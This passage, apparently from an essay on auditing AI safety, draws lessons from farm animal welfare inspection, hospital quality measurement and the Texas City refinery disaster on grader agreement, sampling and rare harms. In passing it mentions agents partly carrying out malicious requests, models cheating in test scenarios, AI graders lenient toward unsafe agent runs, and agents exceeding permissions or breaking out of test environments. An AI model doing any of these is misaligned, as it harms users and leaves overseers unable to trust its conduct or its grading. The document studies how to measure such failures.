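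Giammarino and colleagues call such values unacceptably low for observers who agree so often. When two observers score a yes-or-no indicator, they recommend Bangdiwala's B or Gwet's AC1, less common indexes that stay close to the observed agreement when it is high.

That advice is reasonable for deciding whether an indicator is generally usable, but it suits an audit for rare harms less well. In the table, AC1 is higher for the two auditors who never flagged the same case than for the two who both flagged the same 45. The first pair agree about which cases are clean, but their results don't suggest that they would recognise the same problem. Kappa reflects this, although the estimate is imprecise with so few flagged cases.

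A more direct check is the agreement on flagged cases alone:

positive agreement = 2 × cases both flag ÷ (cases the first flags + cases the second flags)

This gives 0 for the first pair and 0.90 for the second. Giammarino and colleagues mention that some researchers report positive and negative agreement separately, but worry that the extra figures make results harder to interpret. For an audit, the extra figures seem worth including despite this difficulty. An audit report could give the four counts behind the table in one sentence, and readers could then calculate whichever index they prefer.

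### Trained observers on pig farms

Czycholl and colleagues tested nearly the whole Welfare Quality protocol for growing pigs on 24 German farms in 2013. Members of the Welfare Quality project had trained the three observers. In each of 29 assessments, two observers examined the same pigs at the same time without conferring. The researchers treated an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of at least 0.4 as acceptable and at least 0.7 as good.

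| Measure | ICC |
|---|---|
| Coughs per pig | 0.98 |
| Tail biting | 0.88 |
| Severe wounds | 0.84 |
| Use of enrichment material, such as straw | 0.68 |
| Social behaviour | 0.50 |
| Rating of the pigs as "happy" | 0.19 |
| Rating of the pigs as "fearful" | 0.00 |
| Bursitis | 0.00 |

These are all animal-based measures, and their reliability ranges from almost perfect to none. The protocol uses bursitis, a swelling near the leg joints, as a sign that pigs have been lying on uncomfortable floors. On average, the observers found almost identical shares of pigs without it, 55.3 and 55.1 per cent. But on a single farm, their figures could be expected to differ by 40 percentage points or more in either direction. A scheme that checked its assessors only by comparing their averages over many farms would have missed this disagreement.

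The observers had also agreed on more than 85 per cent of the photographs and videos used to check them during the study. Live pigs were harder to assess because they moved about, their legs were dirty and the light was sometimes poor. The trainers had suggested feeling the joints, but this was often impossible with so many loose animals. Assessors who pass a test on clear photographs may therefore still disagree in the barn, and AI graders who practise on short, tidy transcripts may likewise disagree about a long, messy agent run.

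The mood ratings are harder to interpret. Both sets of observers gave the pigs low marks for fear, so the farms may have differed too little for the ICC to detect agreement. When the researchers combined all 20 adjectives into the protocol's single mood score, the ICC rose to 0.62, though other measures of agreement were still just below the acceptable level.

Some parts of the protocol could not be tested. No pig was panting or shivering, so nobody learned whether the observers would have recognised either. Two people also could not independently test how the pigs reacted to a stranger entering the pen, because the first visit might change the pigs' reaction to the second. AI auditors can avoid this problem by giving the same test to two identical copies of a model.

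### Training, attitudes and self-scoring

Assessors might disagree because they care about animals to different degrees. Mullan, Edwards and colleagues examined this in *A pilot investigation of Farm Assurance assessors' attitude to farm animal welfare* (2011). They trained 31 British farm assessors to score pigs for lameness, body and tail lesions, and the need for hospital care, with practice on photographs, individual pigs and whole pens. The assessors also answered a questionnaire, from which the researchers derived two scales, one for how far someone believed that pigs have mental welfare and one for how far they saw pigs as a source of profit.

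Assessors' attitudes made little difference to their scoring. Only 7 of 98 correlations between these scales and the scoring were significant, and chance alone would produce about five at the usual threshold (98 × 0.05 = 4.9). The one hint of an effect was that, in two of the three training sessions, assessors who believed more strongly in pigs' mental welfare recorded more pigs as needing hospital care, but they agreed with the reference scores no more or less than other assessors did.

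After training, the assessors still recorded different prevalences for the same pigs. Mullan and colleagues advised schemes to spend their money on a well-defined protocol, good training and reliability tests, and not to worry about assessors' attitudes. The advice probably applies to AI auditors too, whom people often suspect of being too alarmed or too relaxed about AI. This would be easy to check by giving auditors with different views the same transcripts to score.

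A financial or professional stake in the result may matter more than a general attitude. In *Repeated locomotion scoring of a sow herd to measure lameness* (2012), three to five observers at a time scored the gait of 154 sows up to ten times over 19 months. The farm manager scored the sows as less lame than the researchers and technicians did. The study covered only one manager and one herd, and its abstract gives no reason for the difference. Managers may want their herds to look good, or may get used to how their own sows walk.

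A consistent bias of this kind does less damage if someone measures it. An assessor who scored a sample of sows alongside the manager could estimate the gap and correct the manager's figures for the rest of the year. AI developers score most tests of their own models, and an outsider could estimate their bias by regrading a random sample of the transcripts. Without that sample, a reader cannot tell whether a good score reflects a safe model or lenient grading.

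The sow study also found that agreement was worst for mild abnormalities and improved when the researchers reduced the six-point scale to "sound" and "lame". Agreement improved with practice as well, up to the fifth scoring session. But using fewer categories loses information, so Czycholl and colleagues kept the middle category for wounds, despite its lower reliability, to record mild cases.

### How far human experts agree about AI

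Expert raters also disagree when they assess AI safety, as livestock assessors do on tail biting and bursitis. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated AI models' responses to people with mental health problems. The pooled ICC was 0.27, so about a quarter of the variation in the ratings reflected differences between the responses. The ICC was lowest, at 0.09, for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, and the psychiatrists disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes.

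*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reported better agreement on its main measure. Four raters scored how far models recognised that a user was becoming delusional, and reached an ICC of 0.82. Agreement was slightly higher (0.84) on when a model first treated the problem as a clinical one. But the ICC was only 0.28 for psychoeducation, or explaining mental health to the user, and agreement on a simple flag for referrals was lower still. Only some items in a test may be reliable enough for an audit, so a single reliability figure for the whole test is not very informative.

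Averaging several raters helps. If one rater's ICC is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For psychoeducation, averaging four raters' scores raises the reliability from 0.28 to 4 × 0.28 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.28) = 0.61. Averaging works well when raters disagree because of random slips, but the psychiatrists disagreed systematically. They followed different clinical approaches, and when one scored a response high, others tended to score it low. Averaging two opposed professional opinions may produce a stable score that neither expert would defend.

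Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied a task closer to an auditor's review of a safety plan. They asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the pair that researcher had not spoken to.

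Before discussion the figure was 53 per cent, barely better than chance. After discussion it was 49 per cent overall, and it rose to 68 per cent only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Talking to a colleague did not generally bring a researcher's judgements closer to those of the other pair. Audits usually publish one agreed conclusion, but agreement within a team after a long meeting is poor evidence that a second team would have concluded the same.

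To build a benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements made after discussion in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimated that researchers would match the expert labels on 77 per cent of the 92 remaining pairs. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60 per cent. Since guessing would get half the pairs right, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.54 and 0.20.

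The 77 per cent figure is imprecise because Baig and colleagues often had to compare scores that two different researchers had given to the proposals in a pair. Agreement was 83 per cent on the 50 pairs where another single researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures cover only the clearest cases in the collection, and an auditor cannot restrict a review to the parts of a safety plan on which experts are confident.

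Recordings of the discussions help to explain the disagreements. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9 per cent one did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 6 per cent both found the text confusing. Better preparation could prevent many of these disagreements. But a clearer checklist would not settle the 23 per cent that came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, or the 21 per cent that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

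### AI graders

Evaluators now run far more tests than people could read, so they often use another AI model to grade the results. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of how researchers report the reliability of such tests, describes one direct comparison of graders. Two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84. A single AI grader agreed with the humans at 0.57, a panel of three at 0.43, and a program that looked for set strings of text at only 0.05. The program was close to useless as a grader, even though it would give the same answer every time anyone ran it.

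A panel may do no better than its best member. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three AI models graded replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, and their majority vote reached 0.74. Agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34, for whether the reply embellished the user's delusion, to 0.97, for whether it failed to refer the user to help.

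The prevalence problem also occurs among AI graders. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that one grader gave the same safety label as the others for 84.6 per cent of responses about operational misuse, but its average kappa was 0.02. The graders mostly used the same common label. For violence and extremism, the same grader's kappa was 0.64. A company that reported "85 per cent agreement between graders" for operational misuse would be accurate but would give readers almost no information.

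AI graders also tend to make errors in one direction. The evidence comes from a joint exercise by an international network of government AI safety institutes (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The institutes gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. People and two AI graders then judged whether each agent had behaved safely. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The averages were about 23 and 28 per cent, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*.

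In most languages, the AI graders were more lenient than the human graders. For example, some agents started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask the user a question. People failed these agents for partly complying, but some AI graders passed them because they had not finished. Lenient errors make every model look safer, whereas random errors would partly cancel out in the pass rate. In Mandarin Chinese, the AI graders were stricter than people, so the same correction would not work for every language.

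Human annotators were an imperfect standard. Seah and colleagues report that one annotator might see harm in a run where another saw none, and that some used "not applicable" much more readily than others. They disagreed partly because it was hard to decide what counted as harm. The institutes debated whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The institutes recommend agreeing on such cases before the test begins.

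### Laboratories that test the same model

Unlike two farm assessors looking at the same cow, two AI laboratories each have to build the test themselves. *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) reports the results when the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B in November 2024. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model first scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's run, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the United States'. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2.

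On a reading comprehension test, the model scored 73.3 when Britain tested it, 77.5 when Singapore did and 82.7 when the United States did. The gap came from the teams' choices rather than from mistakes, as the American team had spent longer refining its instructions to the model and had asked it to reason step by step. Britain and the United States reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, though their scores were more than 9 points apart. Those margins covered only random variation within each laboratory's set-up, not the effect of choosing a different set-up.

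The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of unfamiliar games. At its highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 98.6 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for keeping the model's reasoning from one step to the next. At the low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5 and 98.0 per cent.

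One organisation ran both versions, and the benchmark measures skill rather than safety. But safety frameworks often require extra precautions when a model passes some threshold of dangerous skill. If scores on a hacking test depended on the harness as much as scores on these games do, two competent auditors could both read their results correctly and still put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and the provider's is better for finding out what a determined user could get a model to do.

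Set-up does not always affect results this much. In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, institutes varied the instructions and tools they gave to two AI agents, and neither change had a significant effect on how many hacking tasks the agents completed. The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made one of the two models less successful. It is Model E in the full report but Model F in the British summary.

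The institutes completed their first guidance for outside evaluators in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers the settings and scoring rules that evaluators need to align to get comparable results. Agreed settings should reduce accidental differences such as Singapore's, but if all evaluators adopted the same weak set-up, they would agree on figures that were too low.

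### Two teams at one developer

No one seems to have published an audit in which two teams independently assessed the same frontier developer with the same criteria and access. The joint tests came close, but they examined models rather than companies. The Future of Life Institute's index and SaferAI's ratings use different criteria, so their different rankings do not measure disagreement between auditors. The institute could measure disagreement among its experts from their unpublished grades.

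The nearest published case is an index of what developers disclose. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two researchers independently scored ten developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals where its training data came from. They agreed on 85.2 per cent of the scores, with a kappa of 0.67, which implies that they would have agreed on about 55 per cent by chance. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports 89.4 per cent agreement on 13 developers.

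These scorers belonged to one team and used the same collected information. Real audit teams would probably differ more, because they would also choose whom to interview and which records to sample. Even here, the developers' contributions mattered. After seeing their first scores in 2025, developers clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 of the 100 indicators, compared with about 11 on which the two scorers had disagreed.

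### Whether process checks are more reliable

Farmers and assurance schemes have long preferred resource-based measures, partly because assessors seem less likely to disagree about them. *The performance of farm animal assessment* (Roe, Buller and Bull, 2011) notes that people rarely dispute the size of a pen or the number of drinkers in a shed. Defenders of document checks in AI could make the same point. Two auditors will nearly always agree on whether a company has published a safety framework, but two psychiatrists may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was safe.

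The objection is right about counting and about whether a document exists, but an inspector also has to judge whether what is there is good enough. Roe and colleagues cite a 2009 Swedish study by Keeling, which found that inspectors differed significantly in the changes they required of farmers when using resource-based measures. The inspectors were cautious about requiring changes because of the animals' condition. Keeling concluded that concern about variation between inspectors was justified, but that the evidence did not support blaming it on animal-based measures.

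The AI evidence fits this pattern, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Scorers agreed on nearly nine in ten questions about what developers had disclosed. When safety researchers judged which of two research plans was better, they agreed about as often as they would by chance. Auditors face both kinds of question when they assess a safety framework. Two auditors can easily agree that the framework includes a level of risk at which the company will stop a release, but may well disagree about whether that level is low enough.

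Agreement on outcome measures varies in the same way. Observers agreed closely about tail biting and not at all about bursitis. Graders have almost nothing to argue about when an evaluator hides a secret code in a computer system and counts a hacking attempt as successful only if the agent returns the code. Deciding whether an agent's conduct along the way was "reckless" would take much more judgement. The amount of judgement a check requires seems to predict agreement better than whether it concerns process or outcomes.

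Reviewers can disagree badly even about whether a company has met a simple legal duty. In the two reviews of 32 companies under New York City's hiring-algorithm law, the city found one case of non-compliance and the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. If there were exactly 17, each at a different company, and the city's case was among them, the two sets of findings matched for 16 of the 32 companies, and kappa was about 0.06.

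## Sample size, repeat visits and rare harms

Two assessors who agreed about every animal could still give a farm the wrong figure, because they only have time to look at a sample of the herd on one day. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the sample and on whether the farm is still in the same state when somebody relies on the result.

### What fifty hens can prove

*Welfare outcomes assessment in laying hen farm assurance schemes* (Main, Mullan and colleagues, 2012) describes how two British schemes, Freedom Food and the Soil Association's, chose a sample size when they added outcome measures to their inspections of laying hens. Adding more than about half an hour to a visit could reduce the number of farms an assessor visits in a day, so the schemes compromised on 50 birds. The assessor scores five birds from each of ten parts of the house or range, without catching them.

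If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen birds has a problem, the 95 per cent interval for the whole flock is roughly:

*p* ± 2 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Suppose 10 of the 50 birds sampled, or 20 per cent, have lost feathers. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) = 0.057, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the whole flock runs from about 9 to 31 per cent. This interval accounts only for chance in which birds were sampled, not for disagreement between assessors. When groups of trainees scored the same 50 birds for feather loss, the highest and lowest figures in a group differed by 21.8 percentage points on average.

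This much uncertainty makes a pass mark unfair. If a scheme failed every farm with more than 20 per cent of the sample affected, a farm with a true rate of 15 per cent would fail about one visit in eight, and a farm with a true rate of 25 per cent would pass about one in four. Main and colleagues concluded that a limit for individual farms was unlikely to work with 50 birds, though assessors could look at more birds on farms where they suspected a problem. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many birds.

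The same visits give a precise estimate for the scheme as a whole. Fifty birds from each of Freedom Food's 1,067 farms make 53,350 birds, which gives an interval at most 0.9 percentage points wide. For the Soil Association's 250 farms, the interval is at most 1.8 points wide. Freedom Food's members produced about 99 per cent of British eggs from uncaged hens, so its figure would be close to a national rate for such hens. The scheme could tell whether feather loss was falling across the country, even though it couldn't tell a particular farmer much about one flock.

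The size of the flock makes almost no difference to the precision of an estimate. For a sample of 100 birds, the confidence interval is 2.5 per cent narrower in a flock of 2,000 than in an infinitely large flock, and 0.3 per cent narrower in a flock of 16,000. Likewise, an AI auditor who reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations learns about as much whether the company holds a million conversations or a billion.

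Random selection matters more, and it is hard to arrange when the company decides which records exist. The Welfare Quality protocol for pigs has a similar gap, because assessors do not visit the hospital pens where farmers put sick animals. An AI auditor would need to ask whether any customers' conversations are missing from the records, for instance because the company has promised not to store them.

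### Why a thousand test runs may count as fifty

Small samples can be a problem for AI evaluators as well as farm auditors, even though evaluators can run a test thousands of times overnight. The formula for the hens assumes that observations are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the next, and runs of the same test scenario break this assumption. If an agent deletes another team's file in one run, it is more likely than usual to do so in the next, because it faces the same instructions and the same full disk. In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer every time, and 1,000 runs of one prompt amount to a single observation.

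Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If an evaluator runs each scenario *m* times, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, then *n* runs are worth only:

effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Suppose an evaluator runs 25 scenarios, the number used for Gray Swan's cheating rates, 40 times each, and ρ is 0.5. The 1,000 runs give as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.5) = 49 independent runs, about the same effective sample size as for the hens. If the model cheated in 4 per cent of runs, an evaluator who ignored the correlation would report an interval of 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. An interval that accounted for it would run from nearly zero to almost 10 per cent.

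Running the same scenarios ten times as often would raise the effective sample only from 49 to 50. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 250 scenarios, with four runs each, would raise it to 400. The value of ρ varies between tests, but an auditor can estimate it if the evaluator publishes results for each scenario and not just the total number of runs.

Farm schemes visit every member, so differences between farms do not distort the scheme's overall figure. AI evaluators lack this advantage because they cannot test a model in every situation in which people use it. People also devise the test scenarios rather than drawing them at random from those situations, and the formula cannot correct for situations that nobody thought of.

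### Whether a finding lasts until the next visit

A farm certificate usually lasts about a year, so the assessor's findings have to hold beyond the day of the visit. In *How reliable is the multi-criteria evaluation system of the Welfare Quality® protocol*, Czycholl, Kniese and colleagues (2018) tested this on 24 German pig farms. The same trained observer visited each farm six times, when the pigs weighed about 40, 75 and 100 kilograms in each of two consecutive batches. The farmers agreed not to make major changes between visits. The researchers compared visits at equal weights because many measures change as pigs grow.

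They called a score repeatable only if it met limits on four statistics. One of these was the smallest change in a score that an assessor can distinguish from measurement error:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error. The researchers accepted a value of up to 10 points on the 100-point scale, which allows a σ of up to about 3.6 points (10 ÷ 2.77).

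Only one of the protocol's 12 criteria passed every comparison, and none of the four principles did, nor did the overall category. The criterion that passed was the absence of pain from management procedures, a process measure that depends on whether the farmer castrates the pigs and docks their tails. The farmers had promised not to change their management, so the answer could hardly have come out differently. The result therefore gives little support to process measures, because a measure can be stable simply by not recording the things that change.

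The result is also weaker evidence against outcome measures than it seems. The second batch consisted of different pigs, so some of the differences may have been real. Two of the four statistics look poor when farms barely differ, and these farms were much alike, with 89.9 per cent of all assessments ending in the "enhanced" category. Most importantly, the separate measures did better than the scores built from them. Czycholl, Kniese and colleagues (2016), in *Test-retest reliability of the Welfare Quality® animal welfare assessment protocol*, used the same schedule of visits on 23 farms and found acceptable agreement for most measures taken on individual pigs. The exceptions included bursitis, which observers also struggle to agree on, and manure on the body, which varied with the season. The pigs' reaction to people was not repeatable at all. The 2018 paper attributes the unstable scores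 partly to faults in the protocol's calculations.

*Temporal dynamics and intra-farm variability of animal welfare indicators in fattening pigs* (Aguilar-Vega, Velarde and colleagues, 2026) followed one batch of pigs in two buildings of a Spanish farm. The same two assessors applied the full protocol about every two weeks, eight times in one building and seven in the other. In one building, the score for good housing fell from 90.9 (excellent) to as low as 44.7 (acceptable). Much of this decline was real, because the pigs grew from about 33 to 110 kilograms in pens of the same size, which left each pig less room. An assessor making a single visit would therefore have rated the housing much higher in February than in May.

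The overall category was steadier. It changed in only one of the 15 assessments, when the second building rose from acceptable to enhanced for a single visit. Its health score that day was 55.2, just over the threshold of 55, while the other building's best was 54.9.

Results also differed between the two buildings on the same day, although the buildings had the same design and the pigs came from one batch. On average, pigs panicked at the assessor in 68 per cent of the pens in one building and 26 per cent in the other. An assessor who had time for only one building could have reached opposite conclusions about how staff treated the pigs, depending on which one it was.

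Aguilar-Vega and colleagues point out that certifiers usually account for growth by assessing pigs at a standard age, near the end of fattening. This makes farms comparable, but the certificate then gives little information about the first weeks of a pig's life.

### Audit findings with an expiry condition

Repeat audits are much easier to compare for an unchanged AI model than for pigs, which grow between visits. If the developer leaves the model alone, an evaluator who repeats a test a year later should get the same result, apart from the randomness of sampling. But developers rarely leave a model alone. They retrain it, rewrite its system prompt, adjust its filters and connect it to new tools, and users meanwhile find new things to do with it.

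Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They propose that every finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For example, an auditor might report that a model resisted a set of attacks while a particular filter was on and the model had no internet access. If the company then gave the model a browser, the finding would expire that day, even if the certificate showed a later expiry date.

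Auditors would periodically examine governance and safety culture in depth, because these change slowly. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. Software would continuously monitor how the deployed system behaves and whether its settings have drifted.

Expiry by condition suits AI better than a fixed term because many of the changes that matter happen on a known date. A farmer cannot say on which day a herd became lame, but a developer's records should show when it replaced a model. However, the developer learns of the change first and has a commercial reason to call it minor, so somebody would have to decide in advance which changes count. If every small edit to a system prompt cancelled a finding, findings would expire within days. If only a new model name cancelled it, a company could change almost everything else and keep the finding. Changes outside the company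 are even harder to handle, since a new method of attack may defeat the filter when the developer has changed nothing.

Nobody seems to have tested how quickly findings about AI models go out of date. A developer could easily do this by rerunning an old audit's tests on each later version of the model and recording when the results first fell outside the original interval.

### Harms too rare to count

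The most serious objection to relying on outcome measures in AI safety is that some harms are too rare to measure this way. Lameness is common enough to count, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon might do so once in ten million conversations, or never. An audit that had to wait for such cases to measure their rate would be useless.

The formula for the hens fails completely here. If the auditor finds no failures, *p* is zero, the interval has no width, and the auditor appears to have proved that the model never fails. The proper calculation asks how high the failure rate could be without making a clean record surprising. If a model fails in each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

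(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate the record allows | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
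| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If an evaluator runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures, the system could still fail 1,000 times in a million uses. The evidence is weaker if the trials are many runs of a few scenarios. If there are 25 scenarios and every run of a given scenario has the same result, the evaluator effectively has only 25 observations, and more than a tenth of all similar scenarios could still end in failure.

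The rule also assumes that real uses resemble the trials, which is not true of deliberate misuse. Attackers search for a prompt that works rather than picking prompts at random, then reuse it and share it. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary conversations may therefore occur every time they use that prompt.

Evaluators can answer part of the objection in the same way, by having skilled attackers search for the worst cases with the safety filters switched off. A few hundred such attempts may reveal failures that would not appear in millions of ordinary conversations. But if the search finds nothing, the rule of three does not give an upper bound on the failure rate, because the attempts are not a random sample of what other attackers will try. The auditor then has to judge how good the attackers were, which is a question about process.

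### Heart attacks and two imaginary hospitals

The problem of weak outcome data arose earlier in medicine, with a much more common harm. In the 1990s, British health officials began publishing hospitals' death rates so that people could compare them. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated how many patients such a comparison would need. They imagined two hospitals with identical populations, each admitting 450 heart attack patients a year. Hospital A used none of the treatments that trials had shown to save lives, such as aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, and 30 per cent of its patients died. With full use of these treatments, the death rate would be 14 per cent.

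Suppose Hospital B gives the treatments 31 per cent of the time, which brings its death rate down to 25 per cent. An auditor comparing death rates would need about three years of data, covering 1,350 patients at each hospital, to detect the difference reliably. An auditor who instead checked whether patients had received the treatments would need 27 patients from each.

The ratio is so large because the hospitals differ much more in treatment than in deaths. Hospital B's treatment rate is 31 percentage points higher, but the death rates are only 5 points apart, because most heart-attack patients would survive at either hospital and many others would die at either. The required sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap six times as wide requires about a thirty-sixth as many patients.

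In the most extreme comparison, Hospital B's death rate is 29 per cent. The usual formula, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, gives:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.29 × 0.71) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 32,600 patients per hospital

At 450 patients a year, that would take about 73 years, the figure Mant and Hicks report. The difference in treatment would show up after four months. It would still be worth knowing about because it means one life saved for every 100 patients.

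These calculations used hypothetical hospitals, but their assumptions made death rates look like a better measure than they are. They ignored differences between real hospitals in the kinds of patient admitted and in how deaths are recorded. Mant and Hicks also chose a high death rate and generous estimates of the treatments' benefits. With more realistic figures, death rates would be an even weaker guide.

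The argument depends on knowing that the treatments work. Randomised trials had established this for aspirin, and Mant and Hicks call process measures inappropriate where no such evidence exists. Checking whether patients received aspirin also misses other things that keep them alive, such as a good cardiac arrest team. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) describes the same trade-off between process measures, which are more sensitive to differences in quality, and outcome measures, which are of greater interest in themselves and can reflect all aspects of care.

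Few practices in AI safety frameworks have been shown to work in trials, as aspirin has. So an auditor could find in a few days that two AI developers differ in how often a second reviewer signs off on a release, but still not know whether the difference affected safety.

### The injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City restarted a processing unit after maintenance and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. BP then appointed an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The Baker Panel's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) is a warning about outcome measures that are easy to count.

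BP had judged the safety of its refineries mainly by how often workers got hurt. When that rate improved, BP took it as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of explosions. The Baker Panel found that the injury figures had given the company "a false sense of confidence". Most injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which have different causes from explosions and usually hurt one person at a time. A refinery can therefore lower its injury rate by installing handrails and enforcing the speed limit, even as corroding valves make an explosion more likely.

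The figures also affected people's pay. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), safety accounted for 10 per cent of the refinery's bonus scheme and cost for 50 per cent. In 2003 and 2004, the scheme's only safety measure was the injury rate, and BP counted a death in it the same as any other recorded injury. The federal workplace safety agency concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, so it too could overlook serious hazards at sites with low rates.

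More useful outcome figures were available. The refinery had more than 80 releases of flammable hydrocarbons in 2000 and 2001, and a 2002 study cited them as a reason to fear a major accident. Eight serious releases had already come from the vent stack that caused the disaster. None of these releases was as deadly as the disaster, which killed 15 people, but they came from the same kind of failure and were frequent enough to count. BP counted the wrong outcome, so the case doesn't show that outcome measures are useless for rare disasters.

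Ordinary process checks did not prevent the refinery accident either. The Baker Panel was concerned that BP's audits focused on whether the required management systems existed, and apparently did not establish whether those systems made the refineries safer. The CSB found that staff checked off safety requirements they had not met. Some audits and studies found serious problems, but managers did too little about them and acted too late.

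AI developers could repeat BP's mistake with figures that look much more relevant than slips and falls. A falling rate of rude or inaccurate answers is weak evidence of whether a thief could steal the model or an agent could break out of its test environment. Closer equivalents of the hydrocarbon releases would be blocked theft attempts, agents that tried to exceed their permissions, and dangerous requests that got past one safeguard before another stopped them. As with any incident log, the count is informative only if the company looks hard for such events.

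### When a process measure is the better evidence

A process measure is better evidence than an outcome measure when the auditor can't realistically collect a sample that would measure the outcome precisely enough, and independent evidence shows that the process prevents the harm. Giving aspirin to heart attack patients met both conditions. Deaths from heart attacks were common, but comparing two hospitals' death rates could take years, while comparing their treatment would take weeks or months. Cutting a model off from every network comes close to meeting both conditions, though the auditor still has to confirm that the isolation is real. Most practices in AI safety frameworks meet only the first condition, so the auditor has weak evidence from both process and outcome measures and should acknowledge this in the report.

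The auditor also needs to test whether the process works on the day of the audit. This usually means measuring a more immediate outcome, such as whether an alarm sounds when someone triggers it. Individual safeguards fail far more often than disasters happen, so a modest number of trials can reveal these failures.

Suppose a harmful request must get past two safeguards to do damage: the model's own refusal, which fails once in 100 times, and a separate filter, which misses one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a request gets past both once in 100,000 times. An evaluator testing the whole system would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to support that figure. Testing each safeguard separately would take about 300 trials of the refusal and 3,000 of the filter.

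This shortcut works only if the two safeguards fail independently. A prompt that fools the model may be especially likely to fool the filter too, particularly if the filter is a similar model, and the combined failure rate could then be close to that of the better safeguard alone. An auditor should therefore also test the filter on the requests that got past the model. Two safeguards failed together at Texas City on the morning of the explosion, when the tower's level indicator showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm never went off.

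## Certified compliance compared with measured outcomes

If a certificate is a good sign of welfare, animals on certified farms should be better off than those on similar farms without one. Few researchers have compared the two kinds of farm directly. In their comparisons, certified farms break welfare law less often, but their animals are not clearly healthier.

### Dairy cows in the Freedom Food scheme

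*Effect of the RSPCA Freedom Food scheme* (Main, Whay and colleagues, 2003) compared 28 dairy farms in the scheme, now called RSPCA Assured, with 25 other English dairy farms in the winter of 2000/01. The comparison used farm records, the farmers' own estimates of disease and observations of the cows.

The Freedom Food farms did better on 12 indicators, including mastitis, cleanliness and body condition. They did worse on eight, including lameness, difficulty in getting up, and injuries to the hock, a joint in the hind leg. This is weak evidence that their welfare was better overall, because 20 coin tosses would give 12 or more heads about one time in four. The count also treats all the indicators as equally important, although the cattle specialists in the Delphi study ranked lameness first.

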